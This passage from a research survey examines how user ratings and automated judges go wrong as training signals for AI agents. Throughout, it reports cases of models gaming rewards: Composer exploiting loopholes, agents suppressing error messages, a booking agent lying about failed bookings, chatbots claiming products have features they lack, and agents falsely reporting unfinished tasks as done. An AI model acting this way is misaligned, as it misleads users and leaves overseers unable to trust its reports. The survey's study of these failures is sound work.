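A Claude model rated the severity of each case, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in below 1% of those about software development. A coding agent's feedback is therefore much less exposed to this problem than a personal assistant's.

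Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, and this pattern was consistent across topics.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still got more thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values, or accepted judgements that went against them, got far fewer. The second result comes partly from the method, because the classifier often recognised these cases by expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "it wasn't me" about a message Claude drafted is unlikely to click thumbs-up. But the contrast makes sense, because users who still hold a false belief don't know they have a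 reason to mark the agent down.

These data are observational, so they don't show that the distortion caused the thumbs-up. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People in distress, for instance, might be grateful for any attentive reply.

Sharma and colleagues also followed over 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They do not attribute the rise to any one cause. One possible cause is that training on approval made Claude more sycophantic. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months instead of jumping at the release.

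A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the rate also increased within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more open about their problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Better models alone could also produce such a trend. Suppose that of 1,000 rated conversations, 20 are troubling and 500 are complaints about plain mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 750 rated conversations remain, and the troubling share rises from 2% to 2.7% even though the number of troubling conversations is still 20.

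The study also tested whether a reward model would pass users' preferences on to the assistant. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as requests to confirm a dubious claim, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps the reply that the reward model scores highest out of N. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores. If the reward model strongly favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies would rise with N.

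The share of such replies barely changed. The reward model lacked the strong preference for them that the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it did not steer away from them either. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and a company that trained directly on thumbs-up might not have that protection. The model that classified the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, so the true effect may be larger than measured.

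### Praise for going along with the user

Praise can also mean that a model did something it should have refused. Liu and colleagues, whose finding about users coaxing models into harmful tasks was discussed earlier, used conversation logs from WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat gave people free access to a GPT model in exchange for sharing their logs, and they mostly used it for everyday tasks. LMSYS runs a site where people compare anonymous models, often to test them.

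Liu and colleagues first labelled 109 conversations by hand. They marked each user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for missing information. Over half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, but praise was rare.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label larger samples. Compared with the hand labels, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it marked as feedback wasn't feedback. With that caveat, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts in both sets of logs. Reading through examples, they found users praising models for not refusing improper requests.

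In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise scored lowest on average on a separate rubric for prompt quality, and many were jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety training. In WildChat, they scored highest, perhaps because people with clear, demanding requests appreciated good answers. The same praise can therefore mean different things on two services, and a filter that works on one may not work on the other.

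Liu and colleagues then tested whether feedback could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method trained the model towards replies that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. The other methods trained it to imitate new replies that a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote with or without seeing the user's complaint. The table shows how Vicuna, trained with WildChat data, scored on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

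| Training for Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Towards praised replies, away from criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies where users had complained, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New replies where users had complained, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on praise and criticism alone hardly changed the MT-Bench score and lowered the WildBench score. The same training improved Mistral, which started out much weaker. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints gave Vicuna its best MT-Bench score but its worst WildBench score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely.

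Developers had trouble with ratings before chatbots became common. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to improve translation on eBay with feedback from its users. Five-star ratings were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement, but feedback derived from how people searched across languages did improve the translations. A plausible reason is that shoppers have to judge a translation to rate it, whereas they generate search data just by looking for what they want.

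### Work that feels fast

People who use an agent at work may rate it partly by how much time they think it saves. In 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well developers can judge this. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had cut their time by about 20%.

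The slowdown probably no longer holds. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks, and the newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the new data unreliable because 30–50% of the developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI was likely to help most on those tasks, so METR thinks the true gain is probably larger.

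The later results don't settle whether developers have become better at judging their own speed. In another study that year, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

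Developers do seem to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data from the second experiment and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. A developer's feedback may therefore be more useful for choosing which tasks to give an agent than for estimating how much time it saves.

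Users also reward conversations that go smoothly. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, tried to predict users' satisfaction in about 2,100 conversations without using the wording directly. They represented each message as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. They then used these points and the timing of messages to compute features such as how much the model repeated itself and how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal.

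A predictor based on these features picked the more satisfying of two differently rated conversations 68% of the time. A language model that read the full text was right 70% of the time, which was not significantly better, and combining the two raised accuracy to 80%. Some of the predictor's accuracy reflects real quality, since a model that apologises three times in a row has probably failed each time. But if a developer used the predictor as a reward, an agent could raise its score by repeating itself less, even if it solved no more problems.

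### What a complaint can add

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that researchers have underestimated user feedback because they measured its benefits badly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and maths, and had a model plant four kinds of error in them. One error removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. The same model then wrote a complaint in the role of a user, explaining how to fix each error.

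A second model then tried to improve each faulty answer, with or without the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the new answer fixed the problem:

| Model and test | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
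| Gemini-3-Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Much vaguer complaints also helped. When the models were told only that their answers were wrong, Gemini fixed 3.4 percentage points more of the planted errors than it did without feedback, and Qwen fixed about 10 points more.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked an automated judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, to choose between the two new answers without seeing the complaint. They focused on cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem. On real complaints, with answers from Gemini-3-Flash, the judge preferred the fixed answer only 34% of the time, and otherwise chose the unfixed one or called a tie. In further tests, models were worse at judging answers to problems they could not fix without help, which may explain the result. When a model learns something from feedback that it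 would not have found by itself, a similar model may also fail to see the improvement.

This is a serious challenge to the results of Liu and colleagues, who used a reward model to compare answers and GPT-4 to grade the trained models. Both could have failed to detect some of the benefit of feedback. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that a grading error caused the poor WildBench scores.

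The planted errors are the stronger part of their case because the right correction is known. However, the simulated complaints were always accurate, and real users can be wrong. For the real complaints, the grader checked whether the new answer did what the user had asked. This favours the model that had read the complaint, even if the user was mistaken. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the grader on these cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the planted errors, kappa was 0.81.

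The experiment also left out praise, because the aim was to improve faulty answers. The results support using a specific complaint as a clue to what went wrong, but not treating a thumbs-up as proof of success, a practice that the studies of sycophancy call into question. A company could reasonably use the complaints in its logs to find errors while giving little weight to the praise.

### Tasks that users can judge

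None of these studies was designed to compare users' judgement across kinds of task, so any such comparison is partly an inference. Users probably judge best when they know what they asked for and can see whether they got it. For example, Liu and colleagues quote a complaint that asks for a label on the y-axis of a plot. The user needs no expertise to see that the label is missing, and she can check the next version at a glance. The same is true of a reply in the wrong language or a table without the column she asked for.

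Users find it harder to judge advice about their own conduct because they have a stake in the answer. They also struggle to judge an explanation of something they don't know yet, since they would need the knowledge they came for. To estimate time saved, they need to know how long the task would have taken without the agent. The developers METR studied misjudged the time saved, even though they were experts working on their own projects.

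Ratings also depend on when users give them. A user can love the message Claude drafts to an ex-partner, then regret it an hour after sending it. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the low ratings came where users had already acted and regretted it. For tasks like this, a developer would probably learn more by asking about the result later than from a thumbs-up on the draft.

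Users know their own preferences best, but other users may not share them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. The complaint is a good reason to remember that this user wants vegan food, but it doesn't justify making every pasta recipe vegan. When they had a model check real complaints, it judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

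## What does feedback leave out?

Even users who know exactly what they want can react only to what they notice, and most don't react at all. Feedback leaves out sessions nobody rates, actions the user doesn't see, and results that appear after the user has left. An update can therefore improve an agent's measured performance by shifting its failures to cases the feedback doesn't cover.

### Sessions that nobody rates

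Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, an assistant that Google built for its own developers. The 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations and rated something in only 2% of them. Satisfied users often give especially little feedback. In the conversations behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback, because users often leave once they have what they need. Small trials can collect feedback much more often. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), eleven users of a genomics agent submitted 96 pieces of feedback over 111 conversations, but they were participants in a study.

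A 2% sample is large enough for a busy product, but it probably isn't random. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may be more likely to rate conversations with Claude that went notably well or badly.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 sessions and succeeds in 700. Users click thumbs-up after 4% of the successes and thumbs-down after 8% of the failures. A new version succeeds in only 650 sessions but hides its failures, so users click thumbs-down after only 2% of them.

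| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 700 | 650 |
| Thumbs-up | 28 | 26 |
| Failures | 300 | 350 |
| Thumbs-down | 24 | 7 |
| Positive share of ratings | 54% | 79% |
| Success rate | 70% | 65% |

Nobody in this example clicks the wrong button, and the false approval rate is zero for both versions. The score rises because the failures have gone quiet. If s is the success rate, u the share of successes that draw a thumbs-up and d the share of failures that draw a thumbs-down, then

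thumbs-up / thumbs-down = s/(1 − s) × u/d.

The odds of success, s/(1 − s), fell by a fifth, from 2.33 to 1.86, while u/d quadrupled, from 0.5 to 2. Training would also favor the new version, because with a reward of 1 for a thumbs-up, −1 for a thumbs-down and 0 for silence, the average reward per session rises from 0.004 to 0.019.

A developer who divided the number of thumbs-up by all sessions instead of all ratings would see the rate fall from 2.8% to 2.6%, which is at least the right direction. But that difference would reach two standard errors only after about 50,000 sessions of each version, and it is informative only if satisfied users are still as willing to click as before.

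Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to recover the true success rate from ratings like these. They mention a production system whose ratings implied 34% quality when the "recovered" figure was 83%, though the 83% seems to come from a correction rather than from checking answers. Their own test, which is easier to assess, used about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, 62.5% of them as good. They hid the scores and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad answer as on a good one. Only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive.

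Sorting the answers by topic and weighting each topic by its real share of the traffic raised the estimate to just 36%. Each topic's ratings provide only two numbers, the total and how many are positive, but there are three unknowns: the quality of the answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Many combinations of the three fit the ratings equally well, so more ratings of the same kind would not show which is correct. Morandi and Viswanathan reached an estimate of 55% by adding rough assumptions about how often each group responds. The 95% interval, from 38% to 72%, contains the true value but is far too wide to detect a five-point drop.

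The next update can also make such assumptions outdated. In the example above, a developer might have learned from the old version that users were twice as likely to rate a failure as a success. Correcting the new version's ratings on that basis gives an estimated success rate of 88%, further from the real 65% than the uncorrected 79%. Without any assumption about the silent users, the developer can calculate only upper and lower bounds on the success rate.

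Implicit feedback can supply some of what users don't report explicitly. Nam and colleagues had a language model look for sentiment in developers' follow-up messages. It found sentiment in about 8% of turns, while 0.6% of turns received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a checked sample. About seven in eight of the messages with sentiment were negative, so this method finds many more complaints than thumbs ratings do. But it also misses failures that users don't notice.

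### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor uses implicit feedback to train Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that starts with the editor recording how users respond to the current version. The company condenses billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, calculates new weights, and checks the updated model for significant regressions with its own tests. If the model passes, the company releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so several versions can go out in a day.

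The speed ensures that nearly all the data come from the version being trained. With older data, an update is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still raises the reward.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are plausible improvements, and measuring the delay doesn't depend on users' judgment. The other two measures are user reactions, the same kind of evidence that the training rewards, so they can't independently confirm that the code got better. Some users may also have complained less simply because they waited less.

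During training, the model also learned to exploit the two loopholes described earlier, broken tool calls and needless clarifying questions. Both worked by keeping a likely failure out of the record.

Suppose a good edit gets a reward of 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of being good, the average reward for editing is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question gets a higher reward even if the request is perfectly clear. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in their actual reward, which they don't specify, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped sharply if they hadn't stepped in. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

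Any rule for discarding data carries the same risk if the agent's own behaviour can trigger it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that some developers leave out attempts that exceed the maximum length, though Cursor keeps them. One group that left them out found that outputs grew too quickly, possibly because the model could avoid a penalty for failing by exceeding the limit.

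### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit. They still expect live users to be harder to fool than a simulated test, because people trying to get something done are "less forgiving" and each attempt to cheat is effectively a bug report.

This argument has some merit, because programmers will complain about anything that gets in their way, including faults that a test's designer never thought to check for. But Composer's two loopholes are poor examples of this. A user's annoyance at a broken tool call could not have taught Composer anything, because the whole example was discarded. The needless questions came to light because the rate of edits fell, not because many users complained.

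Developers can monitor behaviour that the reward doesn't measure in simulation, without any users, as well as in live training, where this safeguard worked. When Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulated coding environments, it noticed that the model had begun to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. Cursor then added rewards to discourage such habits.

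The rest of the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. Such a reward would leave no room for cheating, but Cursor's fell short at least twice. The reward must also capture what users want when the next update produces new behaviour, which past data can't establish. The argument is most convincing for faults that users run into, such as code that won't compile. It fails for hidden faults, because even the least forgiving user can't complain about a fault they haven't noticed. In the rating example, users didn't complain about 343 of the new version's 350 failures.

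### Actions the user cannot see

A user who sees an agent's reply but not its tool calls has to guess what the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed mathematically how such guesses affect training. Let G be the true value of what the agent did in a session. The evaluator sees only part of the session, such as a log. Her judgement, G_obs, is the average value of the sessions she believes could have produced that log. With unlimited comparisons from such evaluators, standard training favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, which need not have the highest average G.

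One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. The following numbers are invented. The installation works half the time. A success is worth 2, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden one is worth −2, because the user will have to discover it herself. Skipping the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the job or hid an error, and the user thinks hiding is only 10% likely. She therefore values an empty log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2.

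| Behaviour | True average value | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Install, show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 0 | 0.9 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.2 |

Training on the evaluator's judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. This would stop only if, whenever she saw an empty log, she thought the agent had probably hidden an error.

The general result follows from simple bookkeeping. Let E⁺ be the amount by which the evaluator overestimates a session and E⁻ the amount by which she underestimates it, with each set to zero when it doesn't apply. Then, for every session,

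G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻.

If the behaviour that training selects has a higher average G_obs but a lower average G than the truly best behaviour, then its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that its overestimates are larger on average, its underestimates are smaller on average, or both.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the overestimates grow, though this requires no intention to deceive. They call it overjustification when the underestimates shrink and the agent gives up real value to make a better impression. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a suspicious user takes silence to mean that the agent did nothing. The agent can then get a better judgement by printing a long log that she would rather not read. Making users more suspicious is therefore an incomplete remedy for hidden errors, because it rewards the agent for producing showy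 logs.

The theorem assumes that the state of the computer fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that she judges consistently from fixed beliefs. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, her judgements would be right on average and the problem would vanish, but it is hard to know an agent that well when it changes every few hours. The theorem is probably too optimistic because it leaves out agents that tell the user directly how things went, as in the case of the kettle. Kongsilp's agent learned mostly from failures that customers had thanked it for, and in another simulation a booking agent trained on user feedback learned to lie about failed bookings.

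Lang and colleagues tried to correct for the user's limited view in four toy cases, using a training method that was given the evaluator's beliefs. Standard training found the best behaviour in none of the cases, while the corrected method found it in three, one of which they attributed to luck. Even with this correction, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparing logs can't show how much the user would mind the suppression. The method also requires data on what each user believes about things she can't see, which no product records.

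### Results that come after the rating

Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug in the edit surfaces a month later, Cursor could have released 144 newer versions by then. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work for hours in the background, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work. Users can still judge finished work before all its consequences are known.

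Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators the consequences of a response before asking them to rate it. Real consequences take time to appear and can hurt people, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has a language model simulate what the user would do next and what would happen as a result.

The main tests used a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which of three products has it. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the customers and gave the training feedback, either right after the conversation or after the customer had learned whether the purchased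 product had the feature.

In one set of runs, training a chatbot on immediate feedback raised its ratings to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback gave lower ratings, at 0.41, but utility was 0.18. In one example, no television on offer had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

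Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots trained in these ways. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable. Buyers could return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
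| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, but the first chatbot's customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. A developer running an A/B test on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. In an ordinary rating, the chatbot's claims shape the customer's expectations, so exaggeration raises the rating. In a hindsight rating, the outcome comes from a simulation that the chatbot's claims don't influence, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model ran the simulation, even though it was less accurate.

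How far ahead the simulation looks matters more. Suppose each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a single step can vary by at most w. Stopping after N steps can then misstate the difference between two sessions by up to

γᴺ⁺¹ · w/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The shop is an easy case because a single fact about the product determines most of the outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with several stages will need something more elaborate. The participants were also given their shopping requirements and had nothing of their own at stake.

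Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) later studied delayed ratings in real use in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel. It asked for a second rating when they opened an email that seemed related to the conversation, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, the extension captured 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart.

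Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 cases, falling in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. The declines fit the idea that early ratings are too generous, but the evidence is weak. Trust was the only one of five measures that changed significantly (p = 0.045), and the change would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five measures. The repeated surveys may also have lowered some ratings, since one participant said they had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her. The study didn't train a model on the later ratings, so it tests the premise behind RLHS but not the method.

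Delayed ratings have gaps of their own as well. Here 61% of the conversations never got a second rating, although the participants were paid.

### One rating for many steps

Even a timely, correct rating has to cover everything the agent did in the session. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and gives each one a single number. Training then applies that number to every token the model wrote during the attempt, including its reasoning and tool calls, as *Self-Credit* (2026) describes. Cursor does something similar with Composer 2, which summarises its own progress during long tasks. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, so a good summary gains credit along with the edits it made possible. But as *TRACE* (2026) points out, a reward at the end doesn't identify which turns made the answer more or less likely.

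Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, estimated how often training rewards or penalises the wrong steps, using an agent early in its training on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In successful attempts, about 65.3% of the steps did not meaningfully advance the task but still got credit. In failed attempts, about 22.0% of the steps helped but were still penalised.

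This method can work despite such errors because many of them cancel out. A pointless step that is equally common in successes and failures gains as much credit as it loses in the long run, but often not in small batches. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and four of the eight, picked at random, include a pointless second search. The searches split evenly between successes and failures only 51% of the time, so in almost half of such groups the search gains or loses credit by luck. The errors also won't cancel if the agent tends to search twice on easy tasks, because difficulty then confounds the credit for single steps just as it does for whole answers.

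User feedback may also be a reaction to only a small part of the session. When the kettle buyer types "ok thanks", she is responding to the last message. If her reply counts as a rating of the whole session, training also rewards the failed refund call and whatever the agent did after seeing the error.

Cheng, He and colleagues propose a way to give each step its own credit. Their method merges all attempts at a task into one map, in which identical situations become a single point, and measures how many steps each point is from success. It then compares the steps that agents took from the same point. A step earns ω^(d + c), where d is the number of steps left after it, c is its cost and ω is a number below 1. With ω = 0.9 and c = 1, a step that leaves one more step earns 0.81, and one that leaves three earns 0.66. A good step can therefore get credit even if the attempt later failed.

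The method needs several attempts that pass through the same situations, which live users rarely provide. It also needs the successful end points to be marked. If the map marks the kettle buyer's thanks as the goal, the method will accurately identify the steps that lead there, including the false announcement of a refund.

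## Do automated judges avoid these problems?

An automated judge can grade every session, including those that users never rate, and it can read tool calls that users don't see. It also has no personal stake in the answer, unlike a user who asks whether she treated a friend badly. On ordinary computer tasks, the best judges now agree with careful human graders about 90% of the time. But most of their errors are approvals of unfinished work, which agents often report as finished.

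### What a judge sees

A judge's prompt contains the user's request, some record of what the agent did, and a list of grading criteria called a rubric. The judge returns a verdict, such as "success" or a score out of ten, or picks the better of two answers.

The record a judge is given limits which errors it can detect. In the kettle case, a judge that sees only the agent's last message reads that the customer got her refund, while one that also sees the tool calls can find the error. If the payment had failed without an error message, the judge would have to check the payment system itself.

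Agents that operate a browser or a desktop leave long records, so developers have to choose what to show the judge. The simplest judge that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested in *AgentRewardBench* receives the user's request, the agent's actions and stated reasons, and the final page. The judges in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) receive the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has a judge mark, step by step, which part of the task the agent advanced. This can require sending hundreds of screenshots at once, which only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle.

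Screenshots also omit evidence that a task succeeded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists reasons judges reject successful work. For example, an agent may have deleted a database entry that no screen displays, or the proof may appear on an earlier screen while the judge relies on the last one.

The rubric matters too. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded models by hand on its own staff's tasks, using the criteria it applies to employees. The best models met 65% of the criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. A reward equal to the share of criteria met would give such work most of the credit. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it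 was testing. A judge that read only the write-up could easily have missed the mistake.

### Tests and database checks

For some tasks, a program can check the result directly, for example by running the code's tests or looking up whether a reservation exists. These executable checks don't rely on the agent's account of its work, but they can still be wrong.

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents, then checked 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks against those labels. They focused on precision, the share of approvals that are correct. The rules had a precision of 83.8%, and the most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had 69.8%. But the rules approved only 55.9% of the real successes, while the judge approved 83.1%. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer.

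The table shows the success rates each method gave for four agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites modeled on real ones.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge scored every agent too high and the rules scored agents too low, yet both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The gaps are only a few tasks, so both methods may have made this mistake by chance. Even so, a developer who saw the two methods agree would probably have chosen the worse agent.

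A program also checks only what someone thought to specify. In *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), financial advice agents received falsified market data. A standard ranking metric stayed about as high as with clean data, even though the share of the agents' turns that recommended at least one product too risky for the user rose from 46–78% to 65–93%. The metric compared recommendations with experts' general ranking of the products, which did not account for how much risk each user wanted.

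Precision is also hard to carry over from one set of tasks to another, because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. With s as the share of tasks done properly, t as the true approval rate and f as the false one,

precision = s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f).

Suppose a judge approves 83% of successful runs and 17% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds on 32% of tasks, the judge's precision is 70%. On harder tasks, where the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, precision falls to 35%, so about two thirds of the approved runs are failures. A developer who trains on approved runs would get the worst data on the tasks where the agent most needs to improve.

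### Unfinished work that sounds finished

Lù and colleagues give several examples of judges repeating an agent's false account. One agent failed several times to filter a list, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge approved the run because the agent had "applied the filter". Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

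Newer judges are often stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the same benchmark's runs, without screenshots. Judges that write out their answers had a precision of 77–89%, but they approved only 35–65% of the real successes. Kev-4B, a small model that returns decisions instead of text, approved 88.0% of the successes with a precision of 65.3%. Some of this difference comes from settings, since a developer can make a judge like Kev-4B stricter by raising the score it requires for approval. For training, stricter judges are usually safer. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, graders that accepted wrong answers did more harm than one that rejected right ones.

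Sun and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 27 judges and 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7%. It approved about 91% of the successful runs and 11% of the failed ones.

On 284 hard cases, the judge's accuracy fell to 69.7%. A judge that rejected every run would have scored about the same, because 70% of the runs were failures. Sun and colleagues chose these cases partly because human annotators had disagreed about them, so this figure doesn't represent everyday performance. But training may make such cases more common, since an agent gains most from failures that pass as successes.

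In two thirds of all their errors, the judges approved an incomplete task, and this was the most common error for every judge. To see what the verdicts depended on, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the record. Changing which screenshots the judges saw changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts.

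The experiment only partly supports the conclusion that judges rely more on the agent's narrative than on the screen, because the removed text included the agent's actions as well as its narrative. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points, though it changed 11.6% of verdicts. Running the same judge twice with some randomness changes 6–9% of verdicts, so the reasoning has a smaller influence than the main result suggests.

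In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false claims more directly, using simulated customer service tasks in which a program checked the final state of the database. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45–48% of failures, as in the kettle example. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, but that is only one setting, and other differences may explain part of the gap.

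Advani asked five judges to tell false claims of success from true ones and measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than the best in OSReward. The test also left out failures that the agent admitted, which are much easier to spot, so the low scores are compatible with accuracy near 90% on a normal mix of runs.

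Another of Advani's tests, on a set of app tasks, is less informative. Judges had to say whether each task was complete, but their scores measured how well they separated agents that falsely claimed success from those that admitted failure. Every run in this test was a failure, so a perfect judge would have rejected them all and scored 0.5, the same as guessing. The actual judges scored only slightly higher.

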